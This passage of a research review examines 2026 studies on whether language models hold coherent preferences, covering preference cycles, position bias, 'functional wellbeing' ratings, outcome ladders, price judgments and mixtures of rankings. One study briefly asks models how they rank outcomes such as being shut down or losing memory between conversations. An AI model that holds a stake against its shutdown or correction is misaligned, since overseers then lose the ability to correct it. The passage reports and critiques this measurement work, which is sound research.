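But the cause of the cycles matters for the claim that more capable models have more unified values. Two models can have the same ranking and very different cycle rates because one of them processes the second task description less thoroughly, whichever task it describes. If more capable models produce fewer cycles because they process both descriptions properly, that is a useful improvement, but it doesn't make their values more consistent.

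This objection applies less to the results for preference strength because Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of position separately and removed it, though some of its influence may remain. When position decides nearly every answer, the fitting method has little information about preferences and pulls the scores closer together, so a heavily biased model could appear to have weaker preferences than it does. The researchers do not report strength results with the biased models excluded.

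### Size, training and reasoning

The stronger of the 20 models also tend to be newer and to reason before answering, so we can't tell from the trend which of these differences explains it. Wang and colleagues analysed tedium aversion separately for models with and without reasoning, but didn't do the same for cycles.

A few pairs of related models allow a closer comparison of position bias. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3, which answers without reasoning. On Quora, V3 favoured the second option at odds of about 9 to 1, and R1 at less than 3 to 1, which fits the idea that reasoning reduces the bias. On GDPval, however, V3 had almost no bias and R1 had slightly more. Two successive versions of Claude Sonnet, both without reasoning, differed even more. On GDPval, Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option at about 40 to 1, while Sonnet 4.6 favoured the first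 at about 3 to 1. Position bias, which is a source of cycles, can evidently change a great deal between versions of a model, whether or not the model reasons.

Developers also train models to be consistent. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) list several methods that teach a model to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. They expect coherence to keep improving partly for this reason. If they are right, coherence may rise with each generation of models even if model size has no effect.

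They also cite an experiment on OLMo-2-32B, an open model with public versions from different stages of training. Researchers made the model's internal activations more positive or negative and observed whether its choices changed. This had almost no effect on the base model's choices, but an effect appeared during a stage of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Size can't explain the change because the model was the same size throughout. However, the experiment measured what influences the model's choices, not how well those choices fit together.

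### Preferences over a model's own experiences

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) is another extension of the organisation's 2025 work. Ren, Li and colleagues asked models to compare conversations the models had supposedly just had. They call what they measured "functional wellbeing" and take no position on whether the models feel anything.

Williams (2026) describes the method in *Do bots feel bad?*. The researchers generated more than 300 kinds of conversation, including clerical chores, creative collaboration, users in distress and attempts to get round a model's safety rules. They put two of these conversations into a model's context, laid out as though the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They ran such comparisons, some with images or audio clips, on 56 models and fitted Thurstone utilities to the answers. The utilities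 fitted reasonably well across a wide range of models, and better for larger ones.

Some of the resulting preferences match those Wang and colleagues found. On the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* website, intellectual and creative work scores +1.32 and tedious tasks score −0.33, on a scale where zero separates good experiences from bad ones. The match is only rough, because formatting data, which sounds tedious, scores +0.50.

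Ren and colleagues also checked whether different measures of wellbeing agree. After a conversation, they asked the model to rate how happy it felt from 1 to 7, and compared the rating with the utility they had fitted to its choices. The average correlation across 42 models was 0.47, and higher in more capable models. They take this pattern as evidence that the measures reflect one underlying property, which becomes more coherent as models grow.

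A correlation of 0.47 is moderate, and both measures ask about happiness in words, so some agreement is unsurprising. The increase with capability also has a simpler possible explanation. Random variation in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both measures have a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.32. If both reliabilities rise to 0.9, it will be 0.72. More capable models could therefore show more agreement between their ratings and choices just because their answers are less noisy, even if the true correlation is the same.

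The paper also finds that larger models are less happy than smaller ones in the same family, and noise may affect this result too. Its happiness index is the share of conversations that don't produce "confidently negative" experiences. If larger models have more definite preferences, more of their bad conversations will count as confidently negative, even if they rank the conversations exactly as smaller models do.

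The researchers also gave models a "stop button", a tool for ending a conversation, and found that models used it more in conversations with low utility. This is better evidence than a second question about happiness because the model has to act. But Williams notes that the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others, and suggests another explanation for it. Models learn in training which requests are inappropriate, and this could lead them both to end a conversation and to call it sad.

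### What coherent reports can show

Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, accepts that the reports are coherent but thinks this is weak evidence that models have anything like pleasure or pain. A model would also answer consistently if it had preferences without pleasant or unpleasant states, or if it judged which conversations are good and bad. It could also do so by playing a character, and the question may encourage this, because asking which conversation made a model happier presupposes that it can be happy. A more capable model should be better at keeping a character consistent, so the trend with scale doesn't rule out role-play.

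Another of Williams's objections applies to every study that fits utilities to choices. A utility function can summarise an agent's choices without being what produces them. Economists use utility functions this way, and say only that a consistent person behaves as if maximising one. Researchers need evidence from a model's internal workings to show that it compares options on an internal scale.

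Ren and colleagues trained linear probes in 12 open models to predict the utility of a conversation from the model's activations. The probes predicted choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices. Williams regards this as suggestive but points out that the researchers never altered the activations to see whether the choices changed. In 2026, a separate group ran this test on choices between tasks. They could make Gemma 3 27B choose a task it would otherwise have rejected by pushing its activations along the direction their probe had found. Removing that direction left Gemma's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so it is at most part of how Gemma chooses. Pushing activations in the same way had no effect in the larger Qwen3.5 122B, and these experiments give no sign that larger models rely more on an internal utility scale.

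A small study from August 2026 casts more doubt on how well different measures agree. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing memory between conversations. The questions came in five formats, including forced choices, exchange rates and predictions of the model's own choices. The main analysis covers five models because the other three, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers. Of the variation that distinguished one model's ranking from another's, 87.6% depended on the question format and only 12.4% held across formats.

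Hung's calculation leaves out whatever the models have in common. If all five rank interesting work above shutdown in every format, that agreement doesn't count towards the 12.4%. The correlation of 0.47 that Ren and colleagues report includes such agreement, so both results could be right. Hung's finding is a stronger objection to claims about what a particular model prefers than to the claim that models in general have coherent preferences. With only five models, it can't show whether agreement between formats improves with capability.

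## Stricter tests that find less coherence and no clear effect of size

Mazeika and colleagues tested models on a fixed list of outcomes. In June 2026, Ajayi and colleagues published a test of whether models still choose consistently when the outcomes change. They produced better and worse versions of outcomes from that 2025 list and checked whether models became more willing to choose an outcome as it improved. Models often failed this test, and in the one family with three sizes, the largest model did worse than the middle one.

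### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rewrite each outcome six times by changing one property. Three versions are worse than the original and three are better, so the seven form a ladder with the original on the fourth rung. In one ladder, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The human feels only a faint flicker of contentment on the first rung, mild happiness on the third, happiness equal to the happiest moment of their life on the sixth, and even greater happiness on the seventh.

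Some outcomes don't suit this treatment. For example, the researchers left out a rise in the number of Hindus because it isn't clear whether that is good or bad. They built 146 ladders and kept the 100 that passed three checks by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. In one check, GPT-5.5 had to put a ladder's seven shuffled versions in the intended order without a mistake.

They then compared every rung with the same 30 unrelated statements, asking about each pair 20 times across both orders. One of the statements describes saving a single alligator from death. For each ladder and statement, the answers give a seven-point curve showing how often the model chose each rung over the statement. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model has 3,000 curves.

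A coherent model's curve should never fall, however much weight the model gives to alligators. Suppose a model prefers the seventh rung of the happiness ladder to the sixth. If it chooses a human on the sixth rung over the alligator but the alligator over a human on the seventh, it has a preference cycle. A model that gives alligators a lot of weight may always save the alligator, and one that gives them little may never save it, but both produce flat curves, which are coherent.

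On their website, Ajayi and colleagues show a curve that falls twice. It comes from GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM chose ordinary happiness over the alligator less often than it chose mild happiness. It also chose the greatest happiness a person had yet experienced more often than a happiness that surpassed it.

### How the models scored

When models chose between two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves never fell. The table gives this second share for the six models tested both with and without reasoning, along with the share of curves that had a statistically reliable upward trend under the Jonckheere–Terpstra test.

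| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Reliable rise, no reasoning | Reliable rise, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |

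Two small models without reasoning, Ministral 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 58.2% and 60.0%, about the same as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. GLM-4.5 Base, which has had no post-training, scored lowest, at 10.1%.

Disagreement with the researchers over the order of the rungs explains little of GPT-5.4's result. With reasoning, the model ordered 85 of the 100 ladders perfectly when it compared the rungs directly, yet 41.4% of its curves fell at some point. Even if every curve from the other 15 ladders fell, more than a quarter of all its curves must have fallen on ladders that it ordered perfectly. This is the paper's best evidence that the inconsistency comes from the model rather than the test.

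Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the models averaged 38% on personal freedom and 68% on life and species, compared with 39% and 89% with reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning scored 93% on life and species but 43% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, so their choices are least consistent on subjects where people disagree most. The sample is too small to support this. Personal freedom has three ladders, life and species has four, and religion has only one, so a single badly written ladder could account for the whole result on religion.

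### How much a falling curve shows

A curve fails if it dips at any of its six steps. If dips occurred independently, an 8% chance of a dip at each step would leave about 60% of curves passing. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o mispredicted 8% of held-out pairs. A dip is not the same as a wrong prediction, but 92% accuracy in one test and a 60% pass rate in the other could reflect similar amounts of inconsistency. The two papers' findings differ more on whether size helps.

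The size of a dip matters too, because a dip can be compatible with a single utility function if the win rate doesn't cross 50%. In a Bradley-Terry model, a better option never does worse against the same rival, but in the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used, it can. Suppose one rung's mean utility is 1.0 above the alligator's, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1. The AI should choose that rung 84% of the time. If the next rung's mean is 1.2 above the alligator's but the standard deviation is 2, the AI should choose it only 73% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues describe a measure of reliable crossings of 50%, but they don't include it in their tables of results.

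The paper does report how closely each set of seven points fits the nearest curve that only rises or only falls. This measure, isotonic R², averages 0.932 out of 1, which suggests that most curves have a clear overall direction. But a curve that never falls scores 1 by definition, which raises the average. If 59.5% of the curves score 1, the rest must average about 0.83. A curve with win rates of 0, 0, 50, 100, 50, 100 and 100% scores about 0.90, so many of the failures are larger than a slight wobble. A curve that only falls also scores 1, so the measure can't show by itself that models respond to improvements in the right direction.

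Indifference could explain some of the dips. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with no preference still has to name an option, so weak cues may decide its answer. It cites an experiment in which Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option to the choices between lives from different countries that produced the exchange rates in the 2025 paper. GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison.

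Graham and colleagues then asked models 175 questions that were either high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer, 20 times each, and let them say if they had no preference. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the equivalent of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question. The test is lenient by design, and the researchers don't claim it proves the models are coherent. But it supports the view that forced choices between unrelated outcomes, such as human happiness and an alligator's life, make models look less consistent than they are on questions with clear answers. However, Ajayi and colleagues say that win rates in their experiment were mostly near 0 or 1, which we would not expect from an indifferent model, though they give no figures for this.

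### Flat curves and the base model

A flat win-rate curve never falls, so it passes. This makes the score hard to interpret, because a model can score high even if its choices don't depend on the differences between rungs. In the extreme case, a model that always answers "A" has a win rate of 50% at every rung, so it always passes. A model that chooses at random with equal odds on each trial is just as insensitive to those differences, but it would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

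Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score and the flattest curves, with the smallest shares of reliably rising curves (58.0% with reasoning and 63.5% without). Across all 16 configurations, the two measures correlate at about −0.54, so the models that pass most often tend to respond least to the rungs.

Another of the paper's tests supports the same conclusion. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts each model's choices from the rung and the fixed alternative, and tested it on held-out pairs. They then shuffled the rung labels to see how well the formula still predicted choices. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.918 with the true labels and 0.664 with shuffled ones. Opus had the highest shuffled score, about 0.76, which means its choices depend unusually heavily on which alternative it faces.

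Opus could still be coherent despite this. It can tell the rungs apart, since it picked the better one about 98% of the time in direct comparisons. It may consider the gap between, for example, a human life and a car so large that improving the car doesn't change its choice. If so, its curves contain few close decisions, and a high score is weak evidence of whether it would handle close decisions consistently.

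The base model has the opposite problem. The researchers counted the other models' written answers but scored GLM-4.5 Base from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. If those probabilities went directly into the curves, two rungs would almost never tie, and a curve would fail if it fell by even a tenth of a percentage point. A chat model that gives the same answer at two neighbouring rungs gets an exact tie and passes.

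GLM-4.5 Base does much better on the measures that tolerate small dips, ranking second out of 16 on both isotonic fit (0.964) and the share of curves that reliably rise (87.4%). Its curves probably rise with many tiny dips. An appendix instead attributes the high isotonic fit to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but that can't be true of most curves, because the Jonckheere–Terpstra test behind the 87.4% figure counts only upward trends.

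### What the ladders show about size, post-training and reasoning

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that post-training seems to make models more coherent, and that the GLM result strongly supports the idea that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters. But comparing the base model's 10.1% with the hybrid's 79.5% provides only weak evidence, because the two scores come from different procedures. Scoring the hybrid from its probabilities as well would show how much of the gap is real.

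The evidence on size is better but rests mainly on the GPT-5.4 family. Standard GPT-5.4 scored lower than Mini with and without reasoning. A larger share of Mini's curves rose reliably and its isotonic fit was also better, so flat curves don't explain its lead. But Nano, the smallest of the three, did much worse than Mini without reasoning. Three models are enough to show that coherence doesn't always increase with size, but too few to show that size has no effect.

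In direct comparisons between rungs, scores did rise with size. Without reasoning, Nano picked the better rung 95.8% of the time, Mini 98.4% and the standard model 99.0%. The order was the same with reasoning. The results of this easier test match the 2025 trend, but the trend does not hold when the same models compare the rungs with something unrelated.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent than its teacher. This could happen if the small model learned the teacher's most typical answers but not its oddities. The experiment didn't test this, and Nano's 25.3% counts against a simple version of the idea if OpenAI also distilled Nano. A test would need to compare two copies of the same small model, only one of them trained by distillation.

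Reasoning has a clearer effect in some models. It raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points and gave Opus and Nemotron small gains, but it lowered GLM's score by 9 points. In all six models, it also reduced the share of curves that rose reliably, so some of the gains may come from flatter curves. Flatter curves probably don't explain all of the gains, because isotonic fit improved in all three GPT-5.4 models.

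A low output limit could also have affected the GPT-5.4 results. The researchers allowed these models only 150 or 200 tokens (word fragments) when they reasoned, compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning models. If hidden reasoning counted towards the limit, answers that needed more thought would have been cut short and excluded, leaving the easier choices.

### Putting prices on flights, flats and hotels

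In the second strict test, models give amounts of money instead of making choices. People increasingly use language models to turn a description of what someone wants into numbers that a program can act on, such as how much the person would pay for a flight. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether one utility function can reproduce these numbers.

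Each model received a short description of a user, such as someone who mainly wants a short trip, and answered two kinds of question. The first was about the most the user would pay for an item. The second was about two priced offers, and how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them. Suppose a model's answers to the first kind are $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B. If A costs $300 and B costs $350, the user would be $100 better off with A and $150 better off with B, so the price of B could rise by $50 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model's answer to the second kind of question is $120, that is $70 more than its first answers imply.

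In July 2026, the researchers asked six models 300 such questions, 15 times each. The questions covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three user descriptions for each, so every model had nine sets of answers. For each set, the researchers found the utilities that best reproduced the average answers. The table shows the typical remaining error as a percentage of the average price.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
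|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

For five models, the errors in all nine sets were too large to be chance. For Qwen, this was true of only four sets, but its error for hotels was the largest of all, so this doesn't make it more consistent. Inconsistency is harder to detect when a model's answers vary a lot.

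The hotel errors look much worse partly because the hotel questions involve only three rooms, so three utilities have to account for 23 average answers. For flights, 19 utilities account for 38 answers, and this extra freedom can hide a good deal of inconsistency. The small errors for flights and apartments may therefore understate how inconsistent the answers are.

Some of the inconsistencies would change a decision. The researchers compared the two kinds of question on 48 pairs of offers, and the answers differed reliably in 42% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the model. In one to six pairs per model, the two kinds of question reliably led the model to favour opposite offers, so a shopping program would buy a different flight or rent a different apartment depending on which kind it used.

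More capable models did better on some of these measures. The three proprietary models had hotel errors of about 19 to 20%, while the three open models ranged from 23 to 45%. But Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, with six, while Qwen and GPT-5.5 had one each. The researchers didn't test for a trend, and with six models and different reasoning settings, they could not have separated the effect of capability from other differences between the models.

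These results concern a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, so they don't directly show whether it has coherent preferences of its own. The calculation also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at any price, which isn't true for a user on a tight budget. People give inconsistent answers to such questions too, and Ford and colleagues had no human participants, so their results don't show whether models are less consistent than people.

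### Consistent about risk, sensitive to presentation

Models look far more coherent when the options differ in only two numbers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the July 2026 experiment on financial choices, described each investment by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures risk. The 12 models had to answer immediately with a single letter. They always favoured an investment that was better on both measures. Cycles were rare, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1 for 11 of the models and 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

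The models did much worse when something irrelevant changed. When the two options were identical, most models strongly favoured one label, which is harmless in itself. But in the seven open models, position also decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of choices between investments of about equal fitted value.

Another test added a third investment that was worse than both A and B. Adding it shouldn't change the odds of choosing A over B, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the odds change by a factor of k, the score is 2/(1 + k), so unchanged odds score 1 and doubled odds score 0.67. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, whose odds changed roughly fifteenfold.

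Three pairs of models allow a size comparison within a family. Preference strength here is how much one unit of fitted utility changes the log-odds of a choice.

| Model | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Preference strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
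| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.38 |

The larger model in each pair has equal or better transitivity but a worse score for independence. The independence score also penalises strong preferences, so the worse score may not mean that larger models are less coherent. If adding a third option changes the odds from 1,500:1 to 100:1, the score is only 0.125, although the model almost always makes the same choice.

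Buchanan and Foster found direct evidence of this effect by training three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but express it at strengths of 1, 2 and 4. Their independence scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 respectively. Stronger preferences could therefore explain the lower scores of the larger Qwen and Llama models, but not GPT-4o's lower score, because its estimated preference strength is slightly below that of GPT-4o mini.

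When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their thinking before choosing, position bias became stronger in all four, even relative to the strength of their preferences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the odds in favour of the first option rose from about 1.2 to 1 to about 14 to 1. This doesn't contradict the GPT-5.4 results, because asking a small model to explain its thinking is different from using a model that its developer has trained to reason.

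Rewording the question could change the preferences themselves. Buchanan and Foster estimated how much expected return each model would give up to avoid risk. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when they replaced the usual sentences with a compact table. The first estimate implies that Llama should prefer a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% to a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, and the second implies the reverse. Most other models' estimates changed much less, and Gemma 4 31B's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. Llama's transitivity was nearly perfect in both formats, so a test that used only one of them would have missed the change.

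## Whether a model has one ranking or several

A model with several rankings, each consistent, can produce a preference cycle if it uses different rankings for different answers. Chawla and colleagues proposed in 2026 that this explains much of the inconsistency in language models' choices. If they are right, a model whose choices seem incoherent may have several coherent sets of preferences, and could become more consistent by settling on one.

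### How consistent rankings produce a cycle

The idea comes from the theory of voting. Suppose three voters rank three options:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Three voters can each rank A, B and C consistently while their majority preferences form a cycle, with two preferring A to B, two preferring B to C, and two preferring C to A. A language model that used each voter's ranking for a third of its answers would produce the same cycle. Over many trials, its pooled answers would favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by about 2 to 1.

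Chawla and colleagues expect this because language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and post-training adds feedback from many more. We might then expect base models to be less consistent than assistants. GLM-4.5 Base did score low on the ladders, but Ajayi and colleagues scored it differently from the assistants, so its result can't show whether this is true.

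A mixture of rankings doesn't always produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses the ranking A, B, C for 60% of its answers and C, A, B for the other 40%. It will choose A over B every time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. The majority choices all match the first ranking, so a single utility function predicts every one of them. Mazeika and colleagues were also predicting majority choices, so the 92% accuracy they found for GPT-4o doesn't show that it has only one ranking. If a model does have several, a user who asks once may get an answer from a less common one.

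### Strong stochastic transitivity

Chawla and colleagues used a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, to detect hidden rankings like this. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two figures. For example, if it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

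A single ranking with the same amount of random noise in every score always meets this condition. The chance that the model chooses one option over another then depends only on the gap between their scores, and a bigger gap means a higher chance. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so it is at least as big as either. The 60:40 mixture breaks the condition because the model always chooses A over B but chooses A over C only 60% of the time.

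Chawla and colleagues conclude that a violation rules out any single ranking, but this holds only if the noise is the same for every option, which a Thurstone model doesn't require. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. C's utility fluctuates much more than the other two, so the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 1, while any difference involving C has a standard deviation of 3. The model will choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 63% of the time, and A over C 75% of the time. This violates the condition because 75% is less than 84%, even though the model has only one ranking. But a Thurstone model can't produce a full cycle, so GPT-OSS 20B's cycle involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman is stronger evidence against a single ranking than a violation without a cycle.

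### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice (in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment), the more populous of two American cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs.

For every three items, the researchers calculated how far the model fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If it should have chosen A over C at least 80% of the time but did so 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. They then simulated the average shortfall that a single ranking with random noise would produce. The models' average shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task.

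The researchers repeated the test separately for each wording and each order of the options, and found excess violations every time. They did this to check whether their prompts had caused the violations, since half of the wordings gave the model a role, such as professional comedian, and each role might bring out a different ranking.

This check controls for wording but reintroduces position bias. Suppose a model favours the first option, and the fixed order puts C before A but A before B. The bias then helps A against B and hurts it against C, which can create a violation even if the model has one ranking. Fixing the wording and averaging over both orders would have been better. The labels could also bias the results. According to the paper's description of its algorithm, each pair received two random letters and kept them throughout, so if one item was labelled K, a model biased towards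 that letter would favour that item every time the researchers repeated the question.

### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

Better evidence for several rankings comes from predicting choices. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture Bradley–Terry model, which allows up to five rankings. In this model, the language model first picks one of its rankings at random. It then either flips a coin or chooses between the options according to their scores in that ranking. The chance that option i beats option j is

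P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ]

Here πₖ is the share of answers that come from ranking k, αₖ is the chance that such an answer is a coin flip, and θᵢₖ is option i's score in that ranking. The function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose a language model uses one ranking 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and under either ranking it decides a tenth of its answers by coin flip. Based on the scores alone, it would choose A over B 90% of the time under the first ranking and 20% under the second. The coin flips change these rates to 86% and 23%. Overall, the model chooses A with probability 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.23, or about 61%.

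The researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the choices on the held-out pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking, with or without coin flips. Random letters can't explain this result, because a letter's effect in one pair doesn't help predict the choice in another pair with different letters.

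The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities. The researchers say this is because the fits for jokes and cities were close to a single ranking. But by their own count, five of the seven models had well over one ranking for jokes, and four had more than two for cities. These extra rankings seem to add little to the predictions.

### How many rankings, and whether size matters

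The researchers report an effective number of rankings, which depends on how evenly a model uses them. It is exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the share of the time the model uses ranking k. A model that uses two rankings equally scores 2, and one that uses one of the two 90% of the time scores about 1.4. The table gives this number for two tasks, along with the excess shortfall, which is how much more the model violated strong stochastic transitivity than a single noisy ranking would, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a count from a fit that did not converge properly.

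| Model | Rankings, dilemmas | Excess shortfall, dilemmas | Rankings, jokes | Excess shortfall, jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 9.2 | 3.49* | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 7.8 | 1.64* | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 3.9 | 1.88 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.6 | 2.00 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.3 | 3.12 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 1.7 |

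The number of rankings a model has shows no clear trend with size. Gemma 4 31B has fewer rankings than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B on moral dilemmas but more on jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Qwen 2.5 14B come from the same base model, so the difference between their counts must come from later training or from errors in the fit.

The shortfalls give more support to the idea that size helps. On jokes, they are smallest in the three largest models. On cities, they fall from 6.3 points in OLMo 3 7B to 0.02 in Qwen 3.6 35B. On moral dilemmas, however, Qwen 3.6 35B has a shortfall as large as Gemma 3 12B's. Seven models from five developers are weak evidence for a trend. These shortfalls also come from the tests with a fixed order, so part of the fall could just reflect weaker position bias in the larger models.

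A model with fewer rankings isn't necessarily more consistent. GPT-OSS 20B has nearly four rankings on the dilemmas but the smallest shortfall. Gemma 4 31B has one ranking there, yet its choices violate strong stochastic transitivity more than choices from a single ranking should. On half-lives, three models have a count of 1.00, and the researchers suggest that models with little knowledge of the subject may fall back on a single uninformative ranking.

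High counts are uncertain too. DeepSeek's 4.89 is close to the method's maximum of five, and in simulations the method was less accurate when there were five rankings. The same method gives only 2.57 rankings for the many participants in the original Moral Machine experiment. One fairly small model is unlikely to have more moral outlooks than a large group of people, so some of DeepSeek's rankings may be noise.

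Some of the rankings look like recognisable values. Gemma 4 31B protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. This resembles the most common human ranking, which accounts for 59% of people's choices. Another 26% come from a ranking that protects doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. Gemma 3 12B's rankings are harder to make sense of. One saves a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a pushchair.

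Other differences between a model's rankings are factual confusions. DeepSeek-R1 14B puts Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. A city's population is a matter of fact, so this difference isn't evidence of plural values. When a model has several rankings of moral choices, some of the differences between them may also be mistakes.

### Cycles from a single rule

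A model can also produce a cycle without having several rankings, if it compares options on more than one dimension. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed gambles to show this in people. The first offers a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, the next an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on up to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone may follow a single rule of taking the larger prize when the odds are close and the better odds when they are not. This person prefers each gamble to the next, because neighbouring gambles have similar odds, but prefers the last to the first, because their odds are far apart.

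Adding up the probabilities of the choices can distinguish some of these cycles from a mixture of rankings. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. The voting example reaches this limit, with three probabilities of two-thirds. If a model makes each choice 90% of the time, the total is 2.7, so no mixture can explain it. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making* applies this test to people with damage to part of the brain's frontal lobes.

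The test needs the underlying probabilities, which can't be worked out from the win rates that Ajayi and colleagues measured at a temperature of zero. At that temperature, even a model that favours an answer by only 2 to 1 would give it nearly every time. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, instead read the probabilities directly from 20 open models as they chose between gambles like Tversky's.

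Each model faced 30 combinations of gambles and question formats. On average, a model's choices were compatible with a mixture of rankings in 25 to 28 of them, depending on the temperature. This is weak support for mixtures because a model that flipped a coin for every choice would also pass this test. Gemma 3 27B passed only five or six times, so a mixture of consistent rankings can't explain its choices in most combinations. Of the 330 cycles that Song and colleagues found across all the models, 222 ran in the direction that Tversky's rule predicts. They found no consistent relationship between the number of cycles and model size. In the Llama 2 base models, the number rose from 5 at 7 billion parameters to 28 at 13 billion and 32 at 70 billion, but other families did not follow this pattern.

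Chawla and colleagues mention that comparing options on several dimensions could cause cycles, but they tested their mixture only against models with a single ranking. A model with several dimensions might predict the held-out choices just as well. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related options together.

### Rankings that change with the character

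Users can bring out a different ranking by asking a model to play a character, as Mazeika and colleagues did with American politicians. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studied how much of a model's internal machinery for preferences stays the same when it plays a character. The same group changed Gemma 3 27B's choices by altering its activations.

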